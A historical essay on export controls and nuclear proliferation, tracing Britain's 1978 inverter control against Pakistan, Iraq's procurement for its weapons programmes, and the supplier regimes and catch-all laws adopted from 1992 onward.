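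The British asked the United States for its view. According to *UK Inquiry on Exports of Inverters to Pakistan* (Locke, 1978), an American official told them that inverters might fall within the spirit of the trigger list "if not the letter", but that Washington had no information about Pakistani work on centrifuges. Nye questioned the quality of the British intelligence. Craig attributes much of this doubt to the Carter administration's preoccupation with the French reprocessing plant.

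In July, Frank Allaun, a Labour member of parliament who campaigned against nuclear weapons, asked about the inverters in the House of Commons. Tony Benn, the energy secretary, replied that equipment "specially designed" for centrifuge plants now needed a licence, though it had not at the time of the purchase (Hansard, 1978). But a manufacturer could still argue that an inverter with many industrial uses was not specially designed for centrifuges. To be sure of stopping the new order, ministers would have to control inverters whatever they were designed for.

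The British government could have asked Pakistan for a written assurance about the inverters' end use. The Foreign Office decided against it because it expected Pakistan to say that the inverters had nothing to do with a bomb. Britain would then have had to allow the export or openly accuse Pakistan of lying.

The strongest objections to a control came from the Department of Trade. In October 1978 Edmund Dell, the trade secretary, told the foreign secretary, David Owen, that he still doubted whether export controls would work in this case and feared their effect on ordinary trade. (Stewart attributes these objections to an official, but the letter he cites is from "Dell to Owen".) Dell gave way because he saw no other practicable means of stopping the sale. In return, he expected the government to refuse licences only where the inverters could be used with centrifuges and probably would be.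 He also thought it essential to persuade other possible suppliers to follow Britain's example.

Emerson also argued in public that Pakistan could easily get the equipment elsewhere. "There is nothing magic about it," its personnel manager told the *Guardian*. Foreign Office officials recognised that Pakistan had the technology to make inverters itself, and thought that delaying its programme might be the best they could achieve, according to the archive summary *Pages 75-80 from FCO 372113* (2023).

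Owen and Benn accepted the cost to exporters, and the control took effect on 9 November 1978, too late to stop part of the order. Allaun said the following July that a third of the inverters had already gone to Pakistan and that the rest were finished and still in the factory (Hansard, 1979).

Craig points out that the government was less willing to make sacrifices when more money was at stake. In the same months, it was trying to sell India Jaguar strike aircraft in a deal worth about £1 billion, although American officials warned that the sale would make Pakistan more determined to get the bomb. India chose the Jaguar in October 1978.

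### Asking other suppliers to help

Britain began approaching other governments on 26 October. According to the summary *Pages 99-105 from FCO 372113* (2023), it wanted to stop Pakistan placing the order elsewhere, both to slow the weapons programme and to protect the British manufacturer from losing business for nothing. Officials first listed the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland as known makers of suitable inverters, then added Canada, Japan, Australia, Austria, Sweden and Italy as countries that could probably make them.

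The British list left out most of the other states with enough industry to make inverters, among them the Soviet Union, India, Israel and South Africa. The United States was also wary of approaching states close to making nuclear weapons, because they might refuse to cooperate or warn Pakistan, according to the State Department's *Pakistan Proliferation Problem* (1978). So even if every government on the list had agreed, Pakistan would still have had other countries to try.

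Canada, Australia, Italy and Spain broadly supported the request. The Dutch government expected difficulty finding out about orders. Sweden seemed reluctant to control goods outside the trigger list without more specific information. West Germany assured Britain that its law already covered inverters, but the United States later had to make repeated requests before German inverter exports stopped, according to the Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981*, a collection of declassified records.

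The United States had started its own campaign in November 1978, at first mainly to keep Pakistan from finishing the French reprocessing plant. By August 1981 it had sent about 300 formal requests to governments in Europe, Asia and the Middle East. Richard Williamson of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency reported that the requests had stopped some centrifuge parts from France and Switzerland, although 1,000 of the French parts got through. The agency credited the tighter controls with a "two-year delay" to the enrichment programme.

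That estimate deserves some caution, since the agency had helped write the requests and was judging its own work. But the blocked orders probably did cause some delay. Williamson argued that Pakistan was short of engineers and managers, so having to make a part at home delayed it more than it would have delayed an industrial country. The CIA had been more pessimistic in December 1978, when it warned that the suppliers' "best efforts" had not been enough and that Pakistan might still obtain the main components it lacked.

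### Would a working suppliers' group have acted sooner?

Stewart thinks that if the Nuclear Suppliers Group had kept meeting, it would probably have become a key forum for coordinating controls on the dual-use goods that Pakistan and Iraq were seeking. Without those meetings, he argues, governments adopted controls slowly and in reaction to particular purchases.

The pause cannot explain why the first inverters got through, because the group met until September 1977 and Britain had known about the latest order since December 1976. Yet the American official responsible said he first heard of a Pakistani centrifuge programme in October 1977, when a British colleague mentioned the inverters over dinner in Vienna. The United States attended the group's meetings, so Britain had almost certainly not raised the order there.

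Stewart's argument is more convincing for 1978. By March the Americans had proposed putting "grey area" goods on the group's agenda, as Locke noted in his memorandum on the inverters. West German officials had said that the loophole needed discussing, and Britain wanted to close it. Even France, which saw no need for an autumn meeting, told the British in May that it would not block one if the others wanted it. Such a meeting would have coincided with Britain's approaches to other suppliers.

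Agreement would still have been difficult. The Soviet Union belonged to the group, and Britain did not want to discuss the inverters with Moscow in case the Soviets used the affair to draw Pakistan closer. West Germany thought its own controls were adequate. Either could have held up a common list, since the group worked by consensus.

The Zangger Committee kept meeting throughout, so its pace gives a rough idea of how long a dual-use list might have taken. In 1981 Britain asked it to control centrifuge components, and it added centrifuge enrichment to its trigger list in February 1984, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *Zangger Committee*. It took three years to agree on equipment specially designed for nuclear use, which was easier to agree on than ordinary industrial goods. The Nuclear Suppliers Group later agreed on its 1992 dual-use list in only about a year,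 but by then inspectors had uncovered Iraq's weapons programme and France had decided to join the NPT.

Emerson won its first Pakistani order in March 1977, so the control lag for inverters was about 15 years, or 17 counting from the enquiry in 1975. If the suppliers' group had kept meeting, it might have halved the lag. Controls would still have come too late for Pakistan's first working centrifuges, which Stewart dates to 1978, but Pakistan was still trying to buy parts abroad in 1981.

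## How Iraq equipped its weapons programmes through ordinary trade, 1970s to 1991

Iraq was buying for chemical, biological, missile and nuclear programmes at the same time, and it had oil money to pay for them. Pakistan's centrifuge programme, by comparison, was a single project that a shortage of a few parts could hold up. Iraq's purchases are also much easier to study. The Institute for Science and International Security noted in 2001 that, of the countries that had secretly sought nuclear weapons, only Iraq had described its buying methods in detail, because the UN Security Council forced it to open its programmes to inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War.

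The broadest account is *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005) by UNMOVIC, the UN commission that inspected Iraq's chemical weapons, biological weapons and longer-range missiles. It found that more than 200 foreign suppliers, including companies, government agencies and individual brokers, had provided important technology, equipment and materials that went directly into those three programmes between the mid-1970s and 1990. About 80 branches of foreign banks took part in the transactions, and dozens of shipping firms moved the goods. UNMOVIC did not count suppliers to the nuclear programme, which the IAEA investigated, so the total number of suppliers was almost certainly higher.

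At first Iraq had little need to hide its purchases, because no international controls covered dual-use chemical or biological items or missile technology. It opened an account at a foreign bank, approached a manufacturer and signed a contract, and the manufacturer usually shipped the goods directly to Iraq. Suppliers saw obvious reasons for Iraq to order chemical plants, since it had large oil revenues and a growing petrochemical industry.

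### Chemicals, vaccines and missile parts

Iraq's chemical weapons programme bought about 95 per cent of its precursors, the chemicals used to make the finished agents, from abroad. The vast majority of its processing equipment was also foreign. Foreign contractors designed most of the production plants, but nobody had asked them for weapons plants, and much the same equipment can make pesticides. Because the programme relied so heavily on imports, working export controls could have hurt it more than Iraq's other weapons programmes.

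Iraq's biological weapons programme imported most of its production equipment and the nutrients it used to grow bacteria. Hospitals use the same nutrients in diagnostic tests. The programme also took over civilian facilities, including a plant that a foreign contractor had built to make foot-and-mouth vaccine for livestock. Iraq imported missile components, as well as the machinery, tools and raw materials with which it hoped to make its own.

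Some of the goods Iraq bought had only military uses. One foreign company sold it about 6,500 rockets with warheads specifically designed for the nerve agent sarin. Governments could recognise such an order as an arms sale without a new kind of control.

### Nuclear equipment that no list covered

Iraq had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969, so it was already under the full-scope safeguards that suppliers had argued about in the 1970s. Those safeguards did not reveal its weapons programme. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) explains that inspectors visited the Tuwaitha nuclear research centre twice a year, but the facilities they checked occupied not much more than a quarter of the site.

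In 1981 Iraq decided to enrich uranium by electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS), an old American method that uses very large magnets. The method was mostly unclassified and looked within reach of Iraqi industry. *EMIS Procurement*, published in 2003 in the Institute for Science and International Security's series Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks, reports that Iraqi officials also knew that the main equipment, machine tools and software were not on suppliers' nuclear control lists. The gaps in these lists therefore influenced Iraq's choice of method.

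The purchases began in 1982 and looked like orders for heavy industry. Six European companies sold Iraq more than 5,600 tonnes of iron for the magnets, and a Finnish company supplied copper conductors for the coils. For graphite, Iraq settled for the grade just below the one used in nuclear reactors because the lower grade needed no export permit.

Even without export controls, Iraq feared that its purchases would be noticed. The programme needed almost 1,500 high-voltage power supplies of a type that very few companies made, and a large order might have alarmed a supplier's government. Iraq therefore bought about 40, in small orders from seven companies, and copied them, though it still had to import most of the parts for the copies. When inspectors asked whether Iraq could have made the power supplies from scratch, Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the physicist who led the programme, suggested that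 it would have needed a lot to start with.

The EMIS programme is a useful comparison for judging later controls, because it ran late even though no export control list blocked it. Iraq's own foundry could not make suitable iron until June 1990. *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, FAS's digest of IAEA reports, records no indication that Iraq ever produced more than a few grams of weapons-usable material by any method. Poor engineering could evidently delay an Iraqi programme for years by itself, so a delay in a programme that did face controls is weak evidence that the controls caused the delay.

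### What the suppliers knew

UNMOVIC's *Iraq's Procurement Activities* states that some suppliers knew how Iraq would use their goods, but in many cases they did not. The nuclear purchases suggest that some companies could have found out but did not ask.

Universal Voltronics, an American company, seems not to have known what Iraq wanted its power supplies for. In December 1988 it agreed to sell Iraq six of them, after receiving an official letter saying that they were for radio-frequency heating and electrical testing, which was consistent with their general specifications. Five of the six were stable enough for electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS), a method of enriching uranium, but hardly anyone would have seen the significance of this, since no one outside Iraq knew that it had an EMIS programme.

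The German firm Interatom, which built centrifuge plants for Urenco, was harder to fool. In 1989 it gave a course to 22 members of Iraq's centrifuge programme. They had asked for training in a related field, and pretended to be disappointed when Interatom could offer only the training they actually wanted. According to ISIS, one Interatom employee became suspicious and told one of the Iraqi leaders that members of the group were asking sensitive questions. The leader then told them to be more careful.

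A Yugoslav state company designed and built the EMIS plant at Tarmiya under a 1986 contract worth more than $100 million. Iraq told the company that the site would make heavy military equipment. The company's employees seldom asked what a building was for, and when they did, the Iraqis called it a "technological hall" or something equally vague. The employees noticed that their Iraqi supervisor kept having to consult somebody else, and concluded that a West European firm was probably supplying the technology. Once they finished a group of buildings, they handed it over and could not go back in.

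It is less clear how much other suppliers knew. The copper conductors from Finland were so specialised that the Iraqis were nervous about ordering them, yet the company apparently never voiced suspicion. In Austria, the steelmaker Boehler sold a middleman about 100 tonnes of a special steel used in aircraft forgings, which Iraq wanted for centrifuges. A former inspector told exportcontrols.info that Boehler had believed the middleman was buying for Pakistan. If so, Boehler still had good reason to suspect that the steel was for centrifuges. A gap in Austrian law let the steel leave without a licence, and no case went to court.

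H+H Metalform, a German company with seven employees, was plainly complicit. Its annual sales were about 1 million marks in 1984. In 1987 Iraq offered it a contract worth 27.4 million marks for machines to make missile tubes. When the banks refused to finance the work, Iraq lent H+H the money and secretly took half ownership of the company. H+H later sold equipment to Iraq's centrifuge programme and introduced its staff to two German specialists who had worked on Urenco's centrifuges.

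One of them, Bruno Stemmler, flew to Baghdad in August 1988 with a bag full of centrifuge documents. Dietrich Hinze, a co-owner of H+H, asked him whether this was dangerous. Stemmler replied that the documents were "my know-how", according to *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*, in Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks. In 1994 a German court found senior H+H officials guilty of breaking the controls on conventional arms and missiles. Prosecutors learned the details of the centrifuge work over the next two years but brought no further charges.

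Iraq also had reason to fear suppliers that understood the purpose of its orders. In 1987 two German companies, Degussa and Leybold, bid about $120 million for a foundry that Iraq said was for tungsten. Khidir Hamza, who led the Iraqi delegation, said that the companies had realised this was untrue and even helped to invent cover stories for some of the equipment. His superiors turned the bid down because they feared that German technicians would expose the site. They later used the bid as a guide for buying the equipment piece by piece. The claims about what the companies knew and did rest on Hamza's word, which may be biased because he had to explain why his trip had failed.

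West German officials had little chance of catching such sales. In 1988 the export office had about 85 employees for 100,000 applications, or nearly 1,200 each, according to *The Strengths and Weaknesses of National Export Control Regulations and Laws*, in Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks. H+H had hired a retired official from that office as a consultant. When a stubborn licensing officer went on extended leave, the consultant advised H+H to use this "current good fortune" and take its application to the more accommodating substitute.

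### Matrix Churchill

Export licensing depends on honest exporters. Iraq got round this in October 1987, when a company it secretly controlled bought TI Machine Tools of Coventry, one of Britain's leading machine-tool makers, and soon renamed it Matrix Churchill. The new chairman, Safa al-Habobi, also ran a large buying operation for Iraq's arms industry. According to *Matrix Churchill Group*, in Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks, the company told the public and Western governments that its owners were European and Middle Eastern investors.

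Matrix Churchill, which had been close to bankruptcy a few years earlier, had a turnover of about £40 million by 1989, more than £10 million of it from Iraq. It declared civilian uses on its licence applications. In October 1988, for instance, it applied to export equipment that it said was for general mechanical engineering and the production of metal components, but the equipment was really for making long-range artillery rockets. Britain granted that licence and renewed it in July 1990 after it had expired, but Iraq invaded Kuwait before the machines could leave Britain.

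British intelligence knew much of the truth. Two senior Matrix Churchill officials, Paul Henderson and Mark Gutteridge, were giving it information and design drawings from the Iraqi projects. The government still allowed most of the sales because it wanted to protect its sources and learn more from them, and because it feared that other European countries would take the business if Britain refused. Some officials reasoned that Iraq would otherwise buy weapons from the Soviet Union. They also underestimated how far Iraq's nuclear programme had advanced. The case study also cites simple ineptitude as a reason.

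The commercial argument was similar to the one in the Emerson inverter case, but this time British officials had good intelligence and a licence application in front of them, and they still approved the exports. They also knew who they were dealing with. In 1989 the government stopped financial assistance for a former aircraft factory in Northern Ireland after discovering that Matrix Churchill's parent company had a share in it. An official said that Iraq probably wanted the factory's expertise for its missiles. That November, the government licensed the export of Matrix Churchill's machines for an Iraqi munitions plant.

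After the Gulf War, the British government prosecuted Matrix Churchill executives for deceiving the licensing authorities. The prosecutors had convincing evidence of the deception, but the trial collapsed in November 1992 after the defence showed that the government had known the real purpose of the exports at the time and had encouraged them. The scandal led to an inquiry under Sir Richard Scott, a senior judge. His 1996 report detailed how companies had lied about the end use of their exports and how the government had known this and failed to stop them.

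Inspectors learned more than usual about how Iraq used the exports. By the end of 1992 they had found 150 Matrix Churchill machine tools in Iraq and identified 50 of them as part of the missile programme. Iraq had used few, if any, of the machines in its centrifuge programme before the war. Matrix Churchill had helped that programme more directly by making over 600 centrifuge components in its own workshops from Iraqi drawings.

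### American licences worth $1.5 billion

On 11 March 1991 the US Commerce Department released a list of the exports to Iraq that it had licensed since 1985. In *Licensing Mass Destruction*, the Wisconsin Project, a group that campaigns against proliferation, counted 771 approvals on the list for sensitive goods worth more than $1.5 billion, most of them dual-use.

That total is the value of the exports permitted, though people often quote it as a measure of American help for Iraqi weapons. An exporter may ship less than its licence allows, or nothing at all. The total also includes expensive items with no special connection to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, such as $45.8 million of aircraft and helicopters for the Iraqi Air Force. The group's own report says that computers worth $96 million made up a quarter of Iraq's dual-use imports from the United States, which would put those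 imports at about $400 million. The report does not explain why this figure differs from the total. Approvals for seven organisations at the centre of the group's case, among them the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission and the missile programme's buying agency, Nassr, came to only about $21 million.

A small sale can matter to a weapons programme. In early 1988 the Commerce Department approved the export of machine tools and lasers worth $1.4 million to Nassr, whose declared purpose included work on "rocketcases". The Wisconsin Project argues that this equipment may have helped Iraq extend the range of the Scud missiles it fired in 1991. The buyer, the stated purpose and the dates are consistent with that argument. But a licence does not record what a machine later made, and the group had no inspection record that tied this equipment to a particular missile.

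The list is better evidence of how officials made their decisions. An interagency panel that was supposed to examine nuclear-related exports saw only 24 of the 771 cases. In November 1986 the Pentagon warned the Commerce Department that a site called Sa'ad 16 was developing missiles. The department approved eight computer sales to the organisation behind the site, seven of them after the warning. In another case the department noted in its internal records that a buyer was "involved in military matters", then deleted the remark before releasing the list.

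Officials sometimes raised no objection even when exporters themselves reported doubts. In 1989 an employee of an American company told the Commerce Department that Iraq had ordered timing switches for "heavy industrial use" but wanted them to work at the edge of space. He recalled officials saying they had no reason to bar the export if the buyer had stated a civilian use. A furnace maker warned the department that its product could help a nuclear programme, and was told that the furnaces needed no licence. The White House blocked their export in June 1990, after someone outside the government alerted the Pentagon.

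The Wisconsin Project wanted Congress to take licensing away from the Commerce Department, so it had a reason to make the licensing record look as bad as possible. But the ISIS case study of Matrix Churchill describes a similar failure involving the company's American subsidiary. In February 1990 the State Department warned nine governments that Iraq was seeking glass-fibre technology for its missile and nuclear programmes. A few months later, under pressure from the subsidiary and the Iraqi government, the Commerce Department decided that technology for an Iraqi glass-fibre factory needed no licence. The department may not have known about the warning, or it may have judged this type of fibre too ordinary to worry about.

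### The first chemical and missile controls

The first controls aimed at programmes like Iraq's came after Iraqi forces had used chemical weapons against Iran. In 1984, when a UN mission confirmed that chemical weapons had been used in the war, several governments began to require export licences for some of the chemicals needed to make them. But their lists differed, so a buyer who was refused a chemical in one country could order it from another that did not control it.

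In 1985 some of these countries began coordinating their measures through what became the Australia Group, a supplier regime named after the country that convened it. The group aimed to reduce the risk that exporting and transshipping countries would unknowingly help a chemical weapons programme. This could help an unsuspecting supplier, but it could do much less about a company like H+H. According to UNMOVIC, members extended their controls to dual-use chemical and biological equipment later in the 1980s.

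Seven states founded another such group, the Missile Technology Control Regime, in 1987. They agreed to coordinate how they licensed exports of missiles above a certain range and payload, and of the technology for making them.

UNMOVIC dates foreign supplies to Iraq's programmes from the mid-1970s, but does not date the first chemical or missile order. Export controls therefore came at most about ten years after the first orders for chemicals, and twelve years after those for missile technology. Iraq began buying EMIS equipment in 1982, but supplier countries did not agree on common controls for it until 1992.

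### How much the controls hindered Iraq

Iraq acknowledged that the new measures had significantly affected its chemical, biological and missile programmes in the late 1980s. The chemical programme ran short of precursors and equipment. The biological programme tried and failed to buy large fermenters, which drug makers and breweries also use, for a dedicated production plant. The missile regime's guidelines disrupted Iraq's work with another country on a two-stage missile and slowed other missile projects.

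Export controls that hindered a purchase did not necessarily stop the weapons programme. When Iraq could not import fermenters for its biological programme, it took equipment from domestic facilities that had bought it earlier for legitimate purposes, and went on to produce biological agents. Earlier controls might have kept some of that equipment out of Iraq, but only if licensing officers had been willing to refuse exports to a vaccine factory.

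Iraq also changed how it bought goods. It placed orders through chains of brokers and trading companies in third countries, and the goods reached Iraq through a neighbouring state. Some of these intermediaries supplied false end-user certificates. Iraq moved much of its business to companies in countries that had no controls or had not fully applied them. Inside Iraq, civilian bodies placed orders for the weapons programmes. The state oil-refining organisation, for example, handled contracts for the chemical programme. Iraq also tried to buy more of some items than it needed because it expected the controls to tighten.

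Iraq used these methods to obtain more than 1,000 tonnes of chemical precursors through its intermediaries, including several hundred tonnes of one key chemical on a false end-user certificate. The methods also raised the price, since every broker and extra bank account cost money. UNMOVIC does not say by how much, but A. Q. Khan later said that the front companies buying for Pakistan had charged commissions of 15 to 25 per cent.

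The nuclear programme's managers also expected the stricter Western controls of the late 1980s to cost them money and delay their timetable, according to *Illicit Procurement Infrastructure*, in Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks. They and Iraqi intelligence formed a committee, which decided to set up front offices abroad. In late July 1990 an intelligence officer suggested south-east Asia, Argentina or Brazil, while the nuclear programme's representative preferred an industrialised European country, where he thought an office would be easier to run. Iraq invaded Kuwait days later, and the UN imposed an embargo before the plan could be carried out.

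There are two reasons to be careful with Iraq's admission. UNMOVIC drew on Iraq's 2002 declaration to the UN. At the time, Iraq was trying to convince the world that it had no such weapons left, and it had an interest in making its old programmes look hampered. Iraq was also deep in debt after the war with Iran, so some orders may have failed for lack of credit. The Atlanta branch of an Italian state bank, Banca Nazionale del Lavoro, had lent Iraq $2.16 billion without authorisation from Rome.

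Iraq's behaviour nevertheless supports the admission. Iraq was short of cash and would hardly have paid for long chains of brokers and stockpiled equipment if it could still have ordered directly. The controls therefore probably delayed its weapons programmes and made them more expensive. The chemical programme must have been affected early, because it depended on foreign precursors. Nobody has convincingly estimated the length of the delay.

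### How inspectors used the purchase records

The trade that supplied the programmes left invoices, shipping papers and bank transfer records in many countries, and Iraq could not destroy the copies abroad. Inspectors collected them from suppliers and their governments. In Iraq they searched ministries and bank branches, read the markings on crates, and interviewed everyone from senior managers to truck drivers. Iraq knew that some suppliers were talking, but not which ones or how much they had said, so it sometimes named companies that the inspectors had never heard of.

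Information from a supplier helped inspectors uncover Iraq's biological programme. They found the original packaging of imported nutrients for growing bacteria and traced the supplier, which told them what types and quantities Iraq had bought. They used these figures to press Iraq, which reluctantly disclosed parts of its offensive biological programme in 1995. Suppliers' records also led inspectors to dozens of undeclared pieces of chemical equipment, and the serial numbers of imported missiles helped them work out how many Iraq had.

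Equipment gave the nuclear inspectors their first clue. In May 1991 a team visited Tarmiya, a stripped and bombed site where Iraq said it had been making transformers. Thorne recalls that the inspectors were struck by the site's huge electricity supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets, which did not fit that explanation. Intelligence reports and photographs of trucks carrying away the magnets then forced Iraq to declare its enrichment work in July. Iraq also admitted to nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported, some imported from Brazil, Niger and Portugal.

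The IAEA looked closely at Iraq's procurement during its eighth inspection, in November 1991. It reported that a large European foundry had made six iron pieces for an Iraqi state electrical company and, at about the same time, 28 pieces for another European company. Six of the 28 were identical to the pieces made for the Iraqi company, and both sets of six were for Tarmiya. The agency concluded that Iraq had run a "highly successful procurement network".

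Iraq seldom admitted more than it had to. According to the IAEA briefing attached to Annan's *Letter dated 3 December 1997 from the Secretary-General*, Iraq denied that its intelligence service had bought anything for the nuclear programme until the agency produced copies of Iraq's own files. Iraq then said the service had played only a very small part. In its consolidated report, the IAEA (1997) still listed the extent of foreign help among the questions on which it needed more information.

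Early inspection reports named companies whose equipment was found in Iraq but had not been under export controls. A participant in PNNL's *Iraq and Illicit Procurement* remembered the decision to name them as "very controversial". UNMOVIC left the names out of its reports. Governments had shared their most sensitive records only once they were satisfied that the inspectors could keep them secret.

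## The controls rebuilt after Iraq, and how late they came, 1990 to 2004

The Nuclear Suppliers Group held a full meeting in The Hague in March 1991, its first since 1977. By the time inspectors first saw Iraq's enrichment plant at Tarmiya that May, the suppliers had already set up a working group on dual-use goods. This sequence does not quite fit Stewart's account, which gives the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme as the main reason for the meeting.

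Carlton Thorne, who chaired the working group (and is not the Thorne who inspected Iraq), also disputed the usual account. He said that the dual-use problem "was not suddenly discovered" through Iraq's actions, though he gave the Gulf War much of the credit for the support that made an early agreement possible. The British files support his account. Officials in London had understood the problem since the Pakistani inverter affair of the late 1970s. They had struggled to get other governments to accept the burden of a control, and this became easier after Western troops had fought a country that Western companies had helped to equip.

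In 1990, a committee of the NPT review conference called on suppliers to coordinate their controls on goods the treaty's rules did not cover. CoCom was dropping some nuclear-related items from its lists as the Cold War ended. France, which had blocked many proposals in the 1970s, had signalled by March 1991 that it was ready to accept full-scope safeguards.

### What the nuclear suppliers agreed in 1992

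The working group met four times in nine months and reached agreement by February 1992. The full group met in Warsaw and announced its results on 3 April. The new list covered ordinary industrial equipment of the kind Pakistan and Iraq had bought. The members kept it separate from the trigger list and gave it its own guidelines, presumably because no one could send international inspectors to every factory that buys a machine tool. Each government decides for itself whether to license a sale, using criteria the group has agreed.

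Britain's Ministry of Defence feared that members might apply the guidelines to exports to nuclear-weapon states, which could make it harder for Britain to buy equipment for its own nuclear weapons.

The group also made full-scope safeguards a condition of any significant new nuclear export to a country without nuclear weapons, settling a question that had divided it in the 1970s. The United States and Germany already had such a rule, but British officials noted that the national rules differed and that governments had applied them inconsistently. France joined the NPT in August 1992, so the condition did not affect trade between the group's members.

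The rule would not have stopped Iraq, which had hidden its weapons work from inspectors despite such safeguards. The remedy was the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider rights of inspection in each country that accepts it. The safeguards rule also exempted existing contracts. By 1994 other members were worried about Russia's supply of enriched uranium and a nuclear power plant to India. The group could still agree on nothing stronger than "restraint" for enrichment and reprocessing plants.

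The third reform dealt with buyers who tried one country after another. Members now tell one another when they refuse a licence for a listed dual-use item, and commit not to make the refused sale themselves. The early notices circulated so slowly that members decided to move them to a computer system.

Notices of refusal don't help when nobody has refused anything, as when Iraq split its orders for power supplies among several companies. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), a study for the US Congress, suggested that governments also share their approvals to spot such patterns. The Office expected resistance, because companies feared their competitors would learn who was buying from them.

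### Catch-all laws

Any control list leaves out some useful equipment, and Britain was one of the first countries to cover the gap with a catch-all control. Stewart's *'Catch-All' and End Use Controls* dates this control to the 1980s, when the government was worried about chemicals for Iraq, and says it soon covered other weapons. Under the British version, an exporter needs a licence even if it only has grounds for suspicion. Kidd and Hobbs's *Report on the Adequacy of the United Kingdom's Export Controls* notes that such grounds are rather subjective. A skilled buyer may hide the item it wants in a long order for harmless products, or ask for it only after becoming a regular customer.

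Stewart admits that exporters rarely know about a weapons programme and only occasionally suspect one. He credits the control's successes to customs officers and the government's information. Britain has used the control to stop some dangerous exports and perhaps some legitimate ones, and has forced some buyers to go elsewhere.

The American version, introduced under President George H. W. Bush, covered almost anything that an exporter "knows" or "is informed" might go into a chemical, biological or missile programme. For nuclear programmes, the exporter needed only "reason to know". Exporters complained that honest companies now had to investigate their customers, while dishonest ones would never apply for a licence anyway. They also said that officials sometimes warned one company about a buyer but not its competitor, which was then free to make the sale. In December 1993 the Commerce Department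 answered some of these complaints by limiting the rule for chemical, biological and missile programmes to items that a programme would use directly.

By 1994 the United States had not penalised any company for failing to apply for a licence when it should have known it needed one. But officials had stopped questionable sales by telling exporters they needed a licence. The British and American experience suggests that a catch-all law mainly helps a government that already has intelligence about a buyer. That is still a gain, since in the inverter affair Britain had the information but lacked the power to act on it.

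The European Union has a catch-all clause in its common dual-use regulation. Stewart and Bauer (2015) explain in *Dual use export controls* that national authorities still decide each case, without common criteria for assessing risk or access to the same information. In the early 1990s Germany, which then had the strictest controls in the Union, wanted the other members to match them. It apparently lost that argument and pressed instead for a rule letting each member be stricter than the common standard. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that if goods move freely inside a common market, a buyer can have them sent to the member with the weakest enforcement and export them from there.

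### The Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom's members disbanded it in March 1994 before they had decided what its successor would do. The Office of Technology Assessment expected agreement to be difficult without a common enemy. It advised keeping the successor separate from the groups that dealt with nuclear, chemical and missile exports, so that disputes over conventional weapons would not damage those groups.

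The Wassenaar Arrangement, a separate body that began work in 1996, covers conventional arms and the dual-use goods that help to make them. It was meant to fill the gap that CoCom left. It also addresses arms build-ups in countries like Iraq, which CoCom's embargo had not covered.

Its obligations are much weaker than CoCom's, because no member can veto another's sale. The members agree on common lists, but each government makes its own licensing decisions. Members report certain refusals to one another, but may still make a sale that another has refused. The arrangement names no target country, and Russia was a founding member. Kidd and Hobbs counted 40 members and noted that India and China were not among them. India joined in 2017, but China is still not a member.

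### How late the controls came

The table compares the control lag for nuclear goods with the lags for chemical precursors and missile technology. The last column gives the year the UN Security Council required every state to have export controls.

| Technology | First documented purchase | First national control | First multilateral control | Universal legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear dual-use goods | 1976 (Pakistan) | 1978 (Britain, inverters) | 1992 (Nuclear Suppliers Group) | 2004 |
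| Chemical precursors | Mid-1970s at the earliest (Iraq) | 1984 (several governments) | 1985 (Australia Group) | 2004 |
| Missile technology | Mid-1970s at the earliest (Iraq) | 1987 or earlier | 1987 (Missile Technology Control Regime) | 2004 |

Pakistan was already buying valves in bulk by January 1977, so it probably made its first purchases for the centrifuge programme in 1976. Counting from 1976 to 1992, the lag for nuclear goods is 16 years, between the 15 and 17 years for inverters alone.

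Britain, which had good information and a cooperative manufacturer, controlled inverters in 1978, only two years after that date. But this changed only Britain's own rules, and for another 14 years Pakistan could look for a supplier whose government had not done the same.

Britain's two-year delay came from a gap in its law, doubts about the evidence and worry about trade. Stewart blames the longer delay mainly on France and on President Carter's priorities, which kept the Nuclear Suppliers Group from meeting. But Britain could have pressed for a meeting. Instead, in 1981 it took the question of controlling centrifuge components to the Zangger Committee, partly because it had more members and partly, it seems, to get Switzerland to deal with the problem. The committee dealt only with specially designed equipment, so it could do little about ordinary industrial goods. Some governments controlled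 such goods on their own during the 1980s, but their coverage varied widely.

The figures for chemicals and missiles are upper limits. The lag for chemicals was at most about ten years, and nearly all of it passed before any government acted. National and joint controls followed within about a year after the UN confirmed that chemical weapons had been used against Iran. (The Office of Technology Assessment dates the joint controls to 1984, not 1985.) Supplier governments could evidently act quickly, but they waited for proof that the weapons had been used.

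The missile delay, which was at most twelve years, is harder to explain. One likely reason is that much of the same technology launches satellites, so suppliers could disagree about what they were selling. They still disagreed in the 1990s, when Russia planned to sell India rocket engines and the technology to make them. Russia had promised to follow the missile regime's rules, but it argued that the engines and technology suited only space launchers. It dropped the transfer of production technology in July 1993 under American pressure. By then India had received many of the documents, and Russia still planned to deliver four engines.

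### What controls could be expected to do

In 1994 the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that what these controls could achieve depended on the weapon. It thought they had the best chance against nuclear weapons, because the material for a bomb is difficult and expensive to make. Pakistan had given up its early effort to produce plutonium when foreign help ended, but South Africa had devised an enrichment method that needed fewer imports.

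Export controls could make it harder and more expensive to produce good nerve agents safely and in quantity, but were unlikely to stop a determined government. Civilian chemical plants were spreading, and stricter safety standards were leading them to install equipment that only makers of the most toxic compounds had once needed. The office hoped that inspections under the new Chemical Weapons Convention would partly make up for this by checking where such equipment had gone.

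The office expected least from controls on biological weapons, since food processors and drug makers everywhere use the basic equipment. Missile controls could hold back the more advanced missiles, though a country could still deliver a weapon by aircraft. The office's best example was the Condor, an Argentine project whose technology Iraq had wanted for its own missile but did not get.

In the office's view, even badly enforced controls make things harder for a buyer. The buyer has to find a dishonest seller, who may be able to supply one machine but not fifty. It may get no spare parts or technical help, and may have to use a more expensive way of making the weapon. Any illegal purchase may also expose the programme. Iraq's use of brokers and false certificates fits this description well.

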